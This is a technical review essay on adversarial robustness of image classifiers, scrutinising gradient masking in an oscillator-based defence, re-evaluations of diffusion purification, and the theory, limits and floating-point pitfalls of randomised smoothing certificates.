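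OPL uses N = 2 and has 64 oscillators at each location in its feature map. It runs three updates in each of three blocks. The oscillators start in random directions, so the same picture can produce different outputs on different runs. Habibi and colleagues therefore averaged 20 gradients at each step of AutoAttack.

They expect the links to make the network robust because, if a change to the picture disturbs a few oscillators, their neighbours can pull them back. That is plausible for scattered disturbances, but an ℓ∞ adversary may change every pixel and can look for a pattern that pushes whole groups of linked oscillators the wrong way at once.

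Before using any labels, Habibi and colleagues pretrain the network with X-PhiNet, which trains an encoder to predict the features of one view of a picture from another. They make two randomly altered copies of each training picture. One part of the loss rewards a prediction from the first copy for pointing in the same direction as the features of the second, and vice versa. Another part penalises the squared difference between a further prediction and the features of the unaltered picture. A second encoder slowly follows the first, with each update setting its weights to 99% of their old values plus 1% of the first encoder's. After 400 passes through the data, they keep this slow encoder, add a classification layer and train for another 400 passes with labels. The alterations are random rather than chosen to cause mistakes, so there is no obvious reason why this pretraining should protect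 against an adversary.

### Two encoders that the attack cannot tell apart

Habibi and colleagues tested the oscillators and the pretraining separately.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an ordinary network | 82.17% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-50 with predictive pretraining | 82.04% | 0.17% |
| AKOrN | 84.99% | 64.98% |
| AKOrN with predictive pretraining (OPL) | 86.81% | 76.63% |

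The two ordinary networks still classify about 31 and 17 of every 10,000 pictures correctly under attack. Neither has any useful robustness at this budget, but scores this close to zero cannot show whether pretraining improved the ResNet-50's features, because another training run could easily reverse a difference of 14 pictures. Miyato and colleagues had the same difficulty with a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and a convolutional network that repeats its layers, much as AKOrN repeats its updates. All three scored 0.00% under attack, with clean accuracies between 91% and 94%.

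Habibi and colleagues conclude that predictive pretraining does not improve the robustness of a ResNet-50 but improves AKOrN's by 11.65 points. The ResNet-50 result may only reflect the fact that accuracy cannot fall below zero. The gain on AKOrN is real only if the attack works equally well on both oscillator networks, which is doubtful.

### Robustness that disappears at N = 4

When Habibi and colleagues raised the oscillator dimension N from 2 to 4, clean accuracy rose from 86.81% to 92.06%, but attack accuracy fell from 76.63% to 0.03%. Their other N = 4 networks all scored 4.01% or less under attack. Miyato and colleagues had seen the same drop in a network that combined convolution with attention, from 51.56% at N = 2 to 0.00% at N = 4. When they removed the projection from a network that scored 64.9%, its score fell to 0.1%. The arrows keep their length with or without the projection,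 so it only affects how far each one turns.

Habibi and colleagues suggest that N = 2 couples the oscillators so tightly that individual features cannot move in the direction an attack needs, while N = 4 gives the adversary more freedom to move them. They have no theory that predicts which settings will be robust, and Miyato and colleagues also did not explain why N = 2 helps.

Gradient masking is the other possible explanation. Miyato and colleagues observed that the oscillators fluctuate noisily from step to step at N = 2, and gradients computed back through those fluctuations may be of little use for finding adversarial examples. In that case the N = 2 networks could be nearly as fragile as the others, and N = 4 would only make adversarial examples easier to find. The lower clean accuracy at N = 2 doesn't show which explanation is right, because robustness often reduces clean accuracy,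 but Miyato and colleagues also found that N = 2 networks fit their training data badly on other tasks.

The scores also vary more than the main result suggests. Habibi and colleagues' extra experiments include two N = 2 runs listed with identical settings, but attack accuracy was 75.85% in one and 30.13% in the other. Their clean accuracies were close, at 87.91% and 89.61%. The runs may have differed in a setting the list omits. If not, the same training procedure can produce two very different networks, as happened with TRADES.

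### Three diagnostics

Habibi and colleagues knew that randomness and repeated computation can inflate scores, so they ran further attacks.

They increased PGD from 10 steps to 100, with five restarts and averaging five gradients at each step. Accuracy fell from 79.80% at 10 steps to 77.90% at 20, 76.51% at 50 and 76.10% at 100. They read the steady decline as a sign that the gradients are informative. The gradients are evidently of some use, but a longer search usually finds a few more adversarial examples even when its gradients are poor. The levelling off near 76% shows only that this search has stopped improving. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, going from 10 steps to 100 lowered accuracy by just 0.21 points, to 82.11%.

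Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left accuracy at 81.81%. It was needed because the "rand" version of AutoAttack consists of only two gradient attacks. Habibi and colleagues point out that a gradient-free attack often beats gradient attacks when a model masks its gradients, and here it did worse. But Square Attack may do worse simply because it is weak against a randomised model, where random variation in the output will lead it to keep some changes that do not help.

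A defence can have higher accuracy under Square Attack than under AutoAttack, which is the reassuring order, and still lose more accuracy to another attack. One defence proposed by Lee and Kim (2023) in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* kept 89.38% accuracy under Square Attack and 70.47% under AutoAttack, but only 55.82% under PGD with averaged gradients.

The transfer attack produced the most worrying result. Habibi and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD on a ResNet-50 and gave the altered pictures to OPL, which classified 70.59% of them correctly. When they ran 100 steps of PGD on OPL itself, its accuracy was 76.10%. The attack therefore lowered accuracy by 5.5 points more when it used a different network's gradients. The transfer attack was also stronger under the ℓ2 budget, where OPL's accuracy was 78.52%, compared with 82.11% under PGD on OPL itself.

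An adversary who has OPL's weights can do everything a transfer attacker can, and OPL's own gradients should be better than another network's for finding OPL's mistakes. If a search that follows OPL's gradients misses adversarial examples that another network's gradients find, OPL's gradients are probably misleading. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a warning sign, and Habibi and colleagues themselves call it "a canonical signature of gradient masking" when they discuss Square Attack.

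The transfer result also lowers the upper bound on OPL's worst-case accuracy, because an adversarial example counts against a model even if it was made by attacking a different one. The transferred images were within the 8/255 budget and OPL misclassified 29.41% of them, so its worst-case accuracy is at most about 70.6%. No one has certified OPL, so there is no proven lower bound above zero.

Combining AutoAttack with the transfer attack, as AutoAttack combines its own component attacks, could further lower the upper bound on OPL's worst-case accuracy. Beyond the pictures that OPL already got wrong, AutoAttack caused errors on about 10.2% of the test set and the transfer attack on about 16.2%. The combined accuracy is therefore between about 60.4%, if the two attacks succeeded on entirely different pictures, and 70.6%, if the transfer attack succeeded on every picture that AutoAttack did.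 Habibi and colleagues could calculate the exact figure by comparing the results of the two attacks picture by picture.

The benefit of pretraining also looks smaller under transfer. Without pretraining, AKOrN kept 67.05% accuracy under the transfer attack and 64.98% under AutoAttack, so the white-box attack was stronger, as it should be. Pretraining raised accuracy by 11.65 points under AutoAttack but by only 3.54 under transfer, while clean accuracy rose by 1.82 points. Part of the apparent gain may therefore come from gradients that became less useful to an attacker. The comparison cannot prove this, because the success of a transfer attack also depends on how similar the two networks' mistakes are.

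Habibi and colleagues concede that AutoAttack does not establish OPL's worst-case accuracy and that "stronger adaptive attacks may further reduce robust accuracy". They still present 76.63% as their main result and claim a lead of 5.34 points over the best earlier randomised defence.

### How diffusion purification lost its lead

That earlier defence is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It cleans each picture before an ordinary classifier labels it. For the cleaning it uses a diffusion model, a generative model that has learned to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure first adds noise to the altered picture:

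$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_{\text{adv}}+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon,$$

where ε is here Gaussian noise and a smaller α means more of it. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the adversary's change is supposed to disappear with it. Too little noise leaves the adversary's change in place, and too much destroys the content of the picture. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of altered pictures closer to that of clean ones. This does not guarantee that any particular altered picture will get the right label.

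A white-box attacker needs the gradient through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate values takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which avoids storing them by solving a second differential equation for the gradient. They reported 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

Lee and Kim suspected that numerical errors were spoiling these gradients. They replaced the denoising process with one that removed the same amount of noise in fewer steps, and computed gradients through it directly. On one version of DiffPure, PGD reduced accuracy to 74.38% with the adjoint gradients and to 46.84% with the direct ones. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) later obtained the full gradient by recomputing intermediate values as needed. Their attack ran for 200 steps and averaged 20 gradients at each.

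| Evaluation | DiffPure's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | 45.83% |

Doubling the number of steps or the number of averaged gradients did not lower the last figure further. That figure was measured on 512 images, so its standard error is about two percentage points.

Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack was weaker than PGD with averaged gradients: accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD. *DiffAttack* (2023), which describes another attack on purification, attributes AutoAttack's failure to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory limits and the amount of randomness. According to Talluri, DiffBreak, a 2025 project by Kassis and colleagues, broke purification even when the defender takes a majority vote over several cleaned copies. In *TARO* (2026), a DiffPure variant scores 0.0% under one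 of DiffBreak's attacks. That attack makes smooth, low-frequency changes and does not keep to an ℓp budget, so its result is not comparable with the scores at 8/255.

Habibi and colleagues compare OPL with DiffPure's original 71.29% and with the 70.47% that Lee and Kim's defence scored under AutoAttack, although stronger attacks had already lowered both figures. Using the lower figures would widen OPL's lead but would provide little evidence that OPL is robust, because several groups have spent years improving attacks on purification, while only OPL's designers have published attacks on it.

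Networks that compute by solving a differential equation are a closer precedent, because they also classify images by letting an internal state evolve over time. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized Neural ODE Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* describes one that kept 62.35% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD because its solver used adaptive step sizes, which masked the gradients. Two other attacks, one gradient-free, succeeded despite the masking. Lee and Kim re-tested a related defence called SODEF and measured 49.28% accuracy, less than the 53.69% of its underlying classifier alone. OPL takes a fixed number of steps, so adaptive step sizes can't mask its gradients, but its fluctuating oscillators could mask them in another way.

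### Attacks that could settle the question

The best first target for a stronger attack is a version of OPL without randomness, which Habibi and colleagues have already trained. It scored 76.81%, so random starting directions are not needed for a high score. An attacker can target this version without averaging gradients and can use all four parts of standard AutoAttack. If a stronger attack brought its score close to zero, there would be little reason to trust the randomised version, which relies on the same oscillators.

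Adversarial examples built on the N = 4 networks may fool OPL more often than those built on a ResNet-50, because the N = 4 networks share nearly all of OPL's structure and gradient attacks clearly work on them. Examples built on JEM-0 similarly fooled JEM-10. The attacker could also use the transferred examples as starting points for PGD on OPL. If OPL still classified most of the resulting pictures correctly, that would be good evidence that N = 2 makes a network more robust, rather than just making its adversarial examples harder to find.

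An attacker could also run OPL unchanged but compute its gradients through a smoother substitute, for example by leaving out the projection. They could then test this attack on the planted examples of Zimmermann and colleagues. Testing larger budgets would also help, since Habibi and colleagues report ℓ∞ results only at 8/255 and do not show that an unlimited budget brings accuracy to zero. They trained OPL on a single graphics card and have released their training and evaluation code, so another group could run these tests on modest hardware.

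## Randomised smoothing: a guarantee computed from noisy copies

Nobody has certified OPL, and most certifiers have difficulty with large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this difficulty by treating the network as a black box, using only its predictions on noisy copies of a picture to compute a certified radius. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the version in common use. Its theorem applies to any classifier, even one with random components like OPL, and requires no attack.

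### A vote among noisy copies

Call the base classifier f. To make a noisy copy of a picture x, the method adds a separate random number to each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often to such copies:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

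With σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the noise typically has an ℓ2 length of about 14, while the certificates at that noise level cover changes shorter than 1. Cohen and colleagues offer one interpretation, that the large random changes drown out the small adversarial one.

Suppose f gives its most common label to a share p_A of the noisy copies and the runner-up to a share p_B. Then g keeps its label under every change whose ℓ2 length is below

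$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.32. If the remaining tenth of the votes split evenly between two labels, p_B would be 0.05 and the radius would be 0.37. When all the other votes go to one label, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

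Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a guarantee of this kind and used it to train the first certified classifier for ImageNet. They borrowed their inequalities from differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change a computation's output. Their radius was valid but much smaller than necessary. For the votes in the example (0.9 and 0.1, with σ = 0.25), their formula gives about 0.10 instead of 0.32.

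### Why a half-space is the worst case

The proof is easiest with two labels, A and B, where f assigns A to at least a fraction p_A of the noisy copies of x.

1. Fix a change δ and imagine two clouds of points. The original cloud consists of the noisy copies of x, and the shifted cloud consists of the noisy copies of x + δ. Both have the same shape and width, and their centres are a distance ‖δ‖ apart.
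2. The vote at x reveals how much of the original cloud f labels A. The smoothed classifier's label at x + δ depends on how much of the shifted cloud f labels A, which nobody has measured. The proof finds the smallest value this share could have.
3. At a point z, the density of the shifted cloud divided by that of the original cloud is a constant times exp(δ·z/σ²). The ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ and stays the same at right angles to it.
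4. Someone designing f to lose the vote at x + δ would therefore give label A to the points with the lowest ratio, those furthest back against δ, and stop when they made up a share p_A of the original cloud. These points fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Any other design would have to exchange some of them for points beyond the boundary, which count for more in the shifted cloud.
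5. The boundary lies a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x in the direction of δ, so its distance from x + δ is shorter by ‖δ‖. The half-space therefore contains a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the shifted cloud.
6. This share exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so within that distance A must win the vote.

Step 4 is a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell which of two distributions produced a sample. In the example with p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, a change of length 0.2 leaves A with at least 68% of the votes, and a change of length 0.32 could reduce its share to 50%.

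With more than two labels, the proof also bounds the runner-up's share from above. In the worst case, the runner-up's points fill a half-space in the direction of the shift, and its share of the shifted cloud rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Requiring A's smallest possible share to exceed this gives the general formula for R.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that no formula can guarantee a larger radius than R from the vote shares alone. For any change δ longer than R, some base classifier would produce the same vote shares at x but a different winner at x + δ. A real network seldom has a flat boundary in the worst position, so its smoothed classifier may be robust well beyond R.

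The certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. Suppose a base classifier receives a single number and returns −1 if the number is within 0.61 of zero and 1 otherwise. With σ = 1, noisy copies of any number get the label 1 more than half the time, so the smoothed classifier always returns 1 and its true radius is infinite. But at zero, only 54% of noisy copies get the label 1, so the certified radius there is 0.1. Cohen and colleagues show that adjusting the width of the region labelled −1 can make the certified radius arbitrarily small while the true radius stays infinite.

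### Counting the votes

For a neural network, nobody can compute p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run f on a large number of fresh copies, usually 100,000, and count how often the candidate appears.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A from the count, using a method that gives too high a bound with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
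4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

Step 2 uses fresh copies because a label that came first in a small sample may have done so partly by luck. Step 4 calculates the radius as if all the other votes went to a single runner-up. This makes the radius only slightly smaller, since Cohen and colleagues found that most of those votes usually do go to the runner-up.

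If the candidate gets 90,000 of the 100,000 votes, the lower bound is about 0.897, and with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.316, close to the 0.320 it would be if p_A were known to be exactly 0.9. Relying on a finite sample reduces the radius more when the vote is nearly unanimous. After 100,000 votes for the same label, the bound on p_A is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. This limits the radius for any picture to 3.81σ, or 0.95 when σ = 0.25. A million unanimous votes would raise that limit only to about 1.09.

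Because of this limit, certified accuracy drops abruptly to zero in Cohen and colleagues' results. They ran the certification on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, using a 110-layer base classifier they had trained on noisy images. Each column gives certified accuracy at one ℓ2 radius.

| Noise σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
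| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

At σ = 0.25 and radius 1.0, any network would score 0%, however robust it was. If two networks are smoothed with different amounts of noise, the difference between their scores therefore partly reflects the noise levels, and which network scores higher depends on the radius.

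Choosing a different σ for each picture would help, but the proof requires the same σ for the original and the altered picture, and a slight alteration might change which σ is chosen. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to choose σ, certifies that this choice stays the same around the picture, and takes the smaller of the two certified radii. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, this gave a relative improvement of 15.6% over earlier methods that vary the noise, but took about 60% more computation at inference than ordinary smoothing.

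Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. They reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. At the time, no certified method other than smoothing had worked at that scale.

Many of the 100,000 votes are unnecessary. Ten may be enough to show that a picture has no chance of a certificate, but with an ordinary confidence bound the evaluator can't check the result early and then continue sampling, because each check uses up some of the permitted error. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) replaces this bound with a sequence of bounds that all hold at once with the stated probability, so the evaluator can stop as soon as the answer is clear. The paper also improves the fixed-sample bound by adding a random element to its calculation,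 which helps most when the vote is nearly unanimous and so softens the sudden drop to zero.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, go further and avoid most of the runs through the network. They approximate the network's features by a linear function around the picture, estimate how noise would spread the output scores, and draw the votes from that estimate. They report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices. But because the votes no longer come from the network, the confidence bound covers only the sampling error. They give a theoretical argument that their certificates are valid, and the guarantee depends on how well that argument controls the approximation error.

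The theorem holds however f was trained, but a large radius requires f to label noisy copies correctly, and a network trained only on clean pictures usually can't. Lin and colleagues show that certified accuracy drops sharply on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the network is trained without noise. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, found the same with language models that detect attacks in network traffic. Without noise, certified accuracy was between 14% and 33% for three of four combinations of model and dataset, and 57% for the fourth. Training with noise raised it to between 68% and 100% on two of the three datasets.

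Training on random noise takes much less compute than adversarial training because it doesn't require a search for adversarial examples. It still affects comparisons, because a network trained on the right amount of noise can get better certificates than one that wasn't, even if their features are equally good.

### Which classifier the certificate covers

Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false, so a test set of 10,000 pictures would produce at most ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction that turns the reported certified accuracy into a lower bound for the whole test set. At 99.9% confidence, the correction lowers a certified accuracy of 43% on 10,000 pictures by only about 0.2 percentage points.

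A more serious mistake is to apply the smoothed classifier's certificate to the base classifier. In the example with a single number, the base classifier gives the input 0 the label −1, while the smoothed classifier gives it the label 1 and has a certificate for that answer. They disagree even on the unaltered input, so an attack on one gives no bound for the other. An attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could reduce a network's accuracy to 0% while its smoothed version has a certified accuracy of 42% at the same radius. If the attack instead left the base network with 60% accuracy, that would not place either classifier's worst-case accuracy between 42% and 60%. To get an interval, an evaluator has to attack the smoothed classifier. Two-class linear classifiers are an exception, because smoothing leaves them unchanged and the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

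The certificate protects a system in practice only if the system uses the vote. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) point out in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* that the theorem describes a vote over infinitely many copies, whereas a working system counts a limited number and can give different answers to the same picture.

Cohen and colleagues handle this with a prediction procedure that abstains unless one label clearly leads. With 100 copies of each ImageNet picture, it took 0.15 seconds per picture, gave the right label 65% of the time and abstained 12% of the time. Within the certified radius, an adversary can't give a wrong label the majority, but can bring the vote so close to even that the procedure usually abstains.

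### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

The certificates so far cover changes up to a given ℓ2 length, while most of the attack scores for OPL and the multi-resolution classifier use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. An ℓ∞ attack with budget ε can change all d pixel values by ε at once, which gives an ℓ2 length of ε√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore covers every ℓ∞ change up to R/√d. For CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 and √d is about 55.4, so a radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes up to about 0.009, or 2.3/255.

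Covering ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. This is out of reach with σ = 0.25, where 100,000 votes can certify a radius of at most 0.95. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports 10% certified accuracy at radius 1.75 for Cohen and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model, so that model's certified accuracy at 8/255 is at least 10%. The paper's own best models, which use adversarial training, reach 25% at radius 1.75.

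At smaller ℓ∞ budgets, the conversion can still give competitive results. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 50.0% for a network trained for interval bound propagation.

The weakness comes partly from the proof. Cohen and colleagues show that, if only the vote shares are known, the changes that Gaussian smoothing provably withstands form exactly an ℓ2 ball. The ℓ∞ budget is a box. The largest box that fits inside the ball touches it at the corners, where every pixel value changes by the full amount, so the vote shares alone cannot certify a larger box.

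The √d penalty grows with image size. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers a change of only about 0.33/255 to every value, a third of one brightness level. A budget of 8/255 per value corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying that distance would require noise with σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the brightness range.

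Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures can tolerate more noise, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of it. If a picture has twice as many pixels along each side, averaging each block of four halves the noise, so σ and the certified radius can both double. But √d also doubles, so the ℓ∞ guarantee stays the same. To reduce noise of 3.2 to about 0.46, a classifier would have to average blocks of 7 × 7 pixels, which would leave an ImageNet picture only 32 pixels across, with less detail than ImageNet classifiers usually need.

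Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. Researchers soon became more pessimistic about certifying ℓ∞ robustness for large images. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) cites two papers on the problem, one titled *Random smoothing might be unable to certify ℓ∞ robustness for high-dimensional images* and the other describing a "curse of dimensionality".

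The conversion weakens the guarantee only slightly when there are few dimensions. An attacker in Li's study can directly control between 14 and 27 features of the network traffic, so √d is between about 3.7 and 5.2. On two datasets, certificates covered an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 for 55% to 100% of samples, and the median certified radius was 1.8 to 5 times the radius needed for that budget.

### When rounding breaks the proof

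The theorem is about exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every operation. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier that exploits this to obtain false certificates. For a fixed number a, it returns 1 if

$$(x-a)+a=x$$

and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the equation always holds. On a computer, it holds for practically every x that came from adding noise to a, but it often fails for noisy copies of other numbers, because rounding leaves a trace of the number that the noise was added to.

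Voráček and Hein set a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5. All 100,000 noisy copies of a got the label 1, and the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26. The input 0 is within that radius, at a distance of 0.82, but only 46% of its noisy copies got the label 1, so the smoothed classifier returned the label 0.

The proof fails because it relies on the original and shifted clouds of noisy copies overlapping. Rounding separates them only slightly in a single pixel value, but a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and the small separations add up. Voráček and Hein estimate that, for many pictures, another picture differing by no more than 2/255 in any value shares almost no noisy copies with the original. The votes for one picture then provide almost no information about the votes for the other.

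They used this to construct a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with 100% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 3 on 1,000 test pictures, even though every one of those pictures has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could hide such a classifier inside an ordinary network and have it take over only near the test pictures, where it would produce excellent certificates.

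Their repair rounds every noisy pixel value to a whole brightness level before the network receives it. The procedure draws these rounded values directly, using random integers and exactly computed probabilities, so it never adds noise in floating-point arithmetic. For the classifier with a = 210/255, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6, which correctly excludes the point 0.82 away.

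The repair barely changes certification time or certified accuracy on pictures. Certification time on CIFAR-10 rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds per picture when the procedure reused the same noise for the whole test set. On 500 pictures with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 60.2% with the standard procedure and 60.0% with the repaired one. Published certificates for ordinary networks are therefore probably close to correct, although Voráček and Hein caution that finding no counterexample among the networks they tested does not prove this.

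The certificate also depends on the source of randomness. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes attacks that tamper with the noise generator so that the noise no longer follows the distribution the theorem assumes. The noisy copies then give a distorted sample of the classifier's behaviour around the picture, and the calculated confidence is wrong. An auditor who checks only the network and the certification code would miss the tampering.

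### Attacking the vote

Cohen and colleagues attacked their smoothed classifier with a version of projected gradient descent but conceded that it was not maximising the right quantity. Let F_y be the probability that the base network gives to the correct label y. Their attack looked for an altered picture x′ that maximised the average loss over noisy copies,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[-\log F_y(x'+\eta)\big].$$

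Salman and colleagues instead maximised the loss of the average prediction,

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[F_y(x'+\eta)\big].$$

The order of the logarithm and the average matters because the loss on a single copy has no upper limit. The older attack can raise the average loss by making a few copies extremely wrong, even though each copy has only one vote. The newer attack can raise its loss only by lowering the average probability of the correct label, which is much closer to changing the result of the vote.

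Salman and colleagues ran their attack for 20 steps on Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models. When they estimated each gradient from a single noisy copy, the attack was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base network. Using more copies strengthened the attack and narrowed the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, but they saw no noticeable improvement beyond 128 copies. The remaining gap could come from a conservative certificate, a weak attack, or both.

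They then trained base classifiers against this attack so that the smoothed versions would resist it. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 43% to 58%. Across the radii they plotted, the certified accuracy of their best models was higher than the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' best models under attack. A stronger attack could only have widened this lead, so the ranking of the two sets of models is certain, apart from the small chance of false certificates.

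Because the vote uses random noise, its accuracy under attack might partly come from gradient masking. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) tests this by comparing ordinary smoothing with a version that uses the same noise for every prediction. Under PGD, the two had the same accuracy once each vote used about five or more copies. The protection against that attack therefore comes from averaging predictions over many noisy copies of the picture, and evaluators can fix the noise to make attacks simpler and easier to repeat.

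Maho and colleagues attacked smoothed ImageNet classifiers with three methods that use only the final label. With up to 2,000 queries for each of 200 images, they found adversarial examples at average ℓ2 distances at least 30 times the certified radius. Part of this difference comes from the certification procedure. At σ = 0.05, one of their noise levels, even 100,000 unanimous votes would certify a radius of no more than 0.19. Another part probably comes from the attacks, since an adversary who knew the weights could use gradients and might find much closer examples.

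Their attacks also did worse when the vote used fewer copies. Maho and colleagues count this as an advantage for the defender, because a less predictable vote makes it harder for the attacker to locate the boundary between two labels. But this unpredictability also makes the attack a worse measure of robustness, because the ideal vote has the same adversarial examples however many copies the defender counts.

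In one comparison, Maho and colleagues smoothed an ordinary ResNet-50 with σ = 0.15 and a noise-trained one with σ = 0.25. Both lost about 12 points of clean accuracy and were about equally robust against the attacks, but the noise-trained network had larger certified radii. It may really be more robust in a way that attacks using only predicted labels could not detect. But certified radii also grow in proportion to σ for the same vote shares, so they could differ even if the true distances to the nearest adversarial examples did not.

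## An information-bottleneck representation compared by certificates

Randomised smoothing works on any classifier, so researchers can also use it to compare encoders that were not trained to resist attacks. Jeong and colleagues did this for three training objectives on the same architecture: cross-entropy, the variational information bottleneck (VIB), and their extension of VIB, the nuisance-extended information bottleneck (NIB). At an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 39.6% with VIB and 56.8% with NIB. They reported no attack on any of the three networks, so the comparison uses only lower bounds on worst-case accuracy.

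### Compressing a picture into a code

An encoder trained with cross-entropy can lower its loss by using any feature that predicts the label in the training set. If most training pictures of ships have a blue background, the encoder can do well by detecting blue and may learn little about hulls or masts. Jeong and colleagues call such features shortcuts. A shortcut fails when a change to the picture removes it but leaves the ship.

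The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999, limits what the encoder may keep. It uses mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a picture x, its label y and its code z, the encoder maximises

$$I(z;y)-\beta\,I(x;z).$$

The first term rewards information about the label, and the second penalizes all information about the image, with weight β. The representation should then omit details that do not help predict the label, perhaps including the faint patterns that adversaries exploit.

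Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large network, so VIB optimises a bound on them. Its encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each feature and draws z at random from that distribution, p(z|x). The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y\,|\,z)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\,|\,x)\,\|\,r(z)\big),$$

where q is the classifier that reads the code, r is a standard normal distribution, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. If every picture's code had the distribution r, the code would reveal nothing about the picture. The encoder therefore pays for each way in which it makes codes differ.

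Bottleneck networks once had high measured accuracy under attack. Korshunova and colleagues tested VIB on MNIST with a single-step attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image uniformly grey. A ten-class classifier can only guess on such images, yet the measured accuracy was above 10%, so the attack was missing adversarial examples. At a budget of 0.2, PGD with enough restarts reduced accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10, results for a related bottleneck varied widely between random seeds. Its best network kept 15.8% accuracy under strong attacks, compared with zero for ordinary networks. Korshunova and colleagues could not tell how much of the variation came from training and how much from imperfect attacks, and they called the evidence for a robustness gain inconclusive.

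They also built a small problem that a bottleneck ought to solve well. Each input has two numbers. The first lies between 0 and 10 for one class and between −10 and 0 for the other, so its sign always gives the label. The second lies between −1 and 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. An ideal bottleneck would keep only the first number's sign, and an attacker usually has to shift that number a long way to flip it. The VIB classifier they trained also relied on the second number, which an attacker could exploit by shifting that number by 1.

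### A second code for everything else

Jeong and colleagues argue that a bottleneck can increase reliance on shortcuts. Once a shortcut predicts the label, further evidence for the same label adds little to the first term but still increases the penalty in the second, so the encoder may discard it. They instead want a code that contains every signal related to the label, so that some signals survive however the image is changed.

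In principle, they could train against an adversary who may change x into any x̂ that still contains as much information about the label:

$$\min_{\hat x}\ I\big(f(\hat x);y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(\hat x;y)=I(x;y).$$

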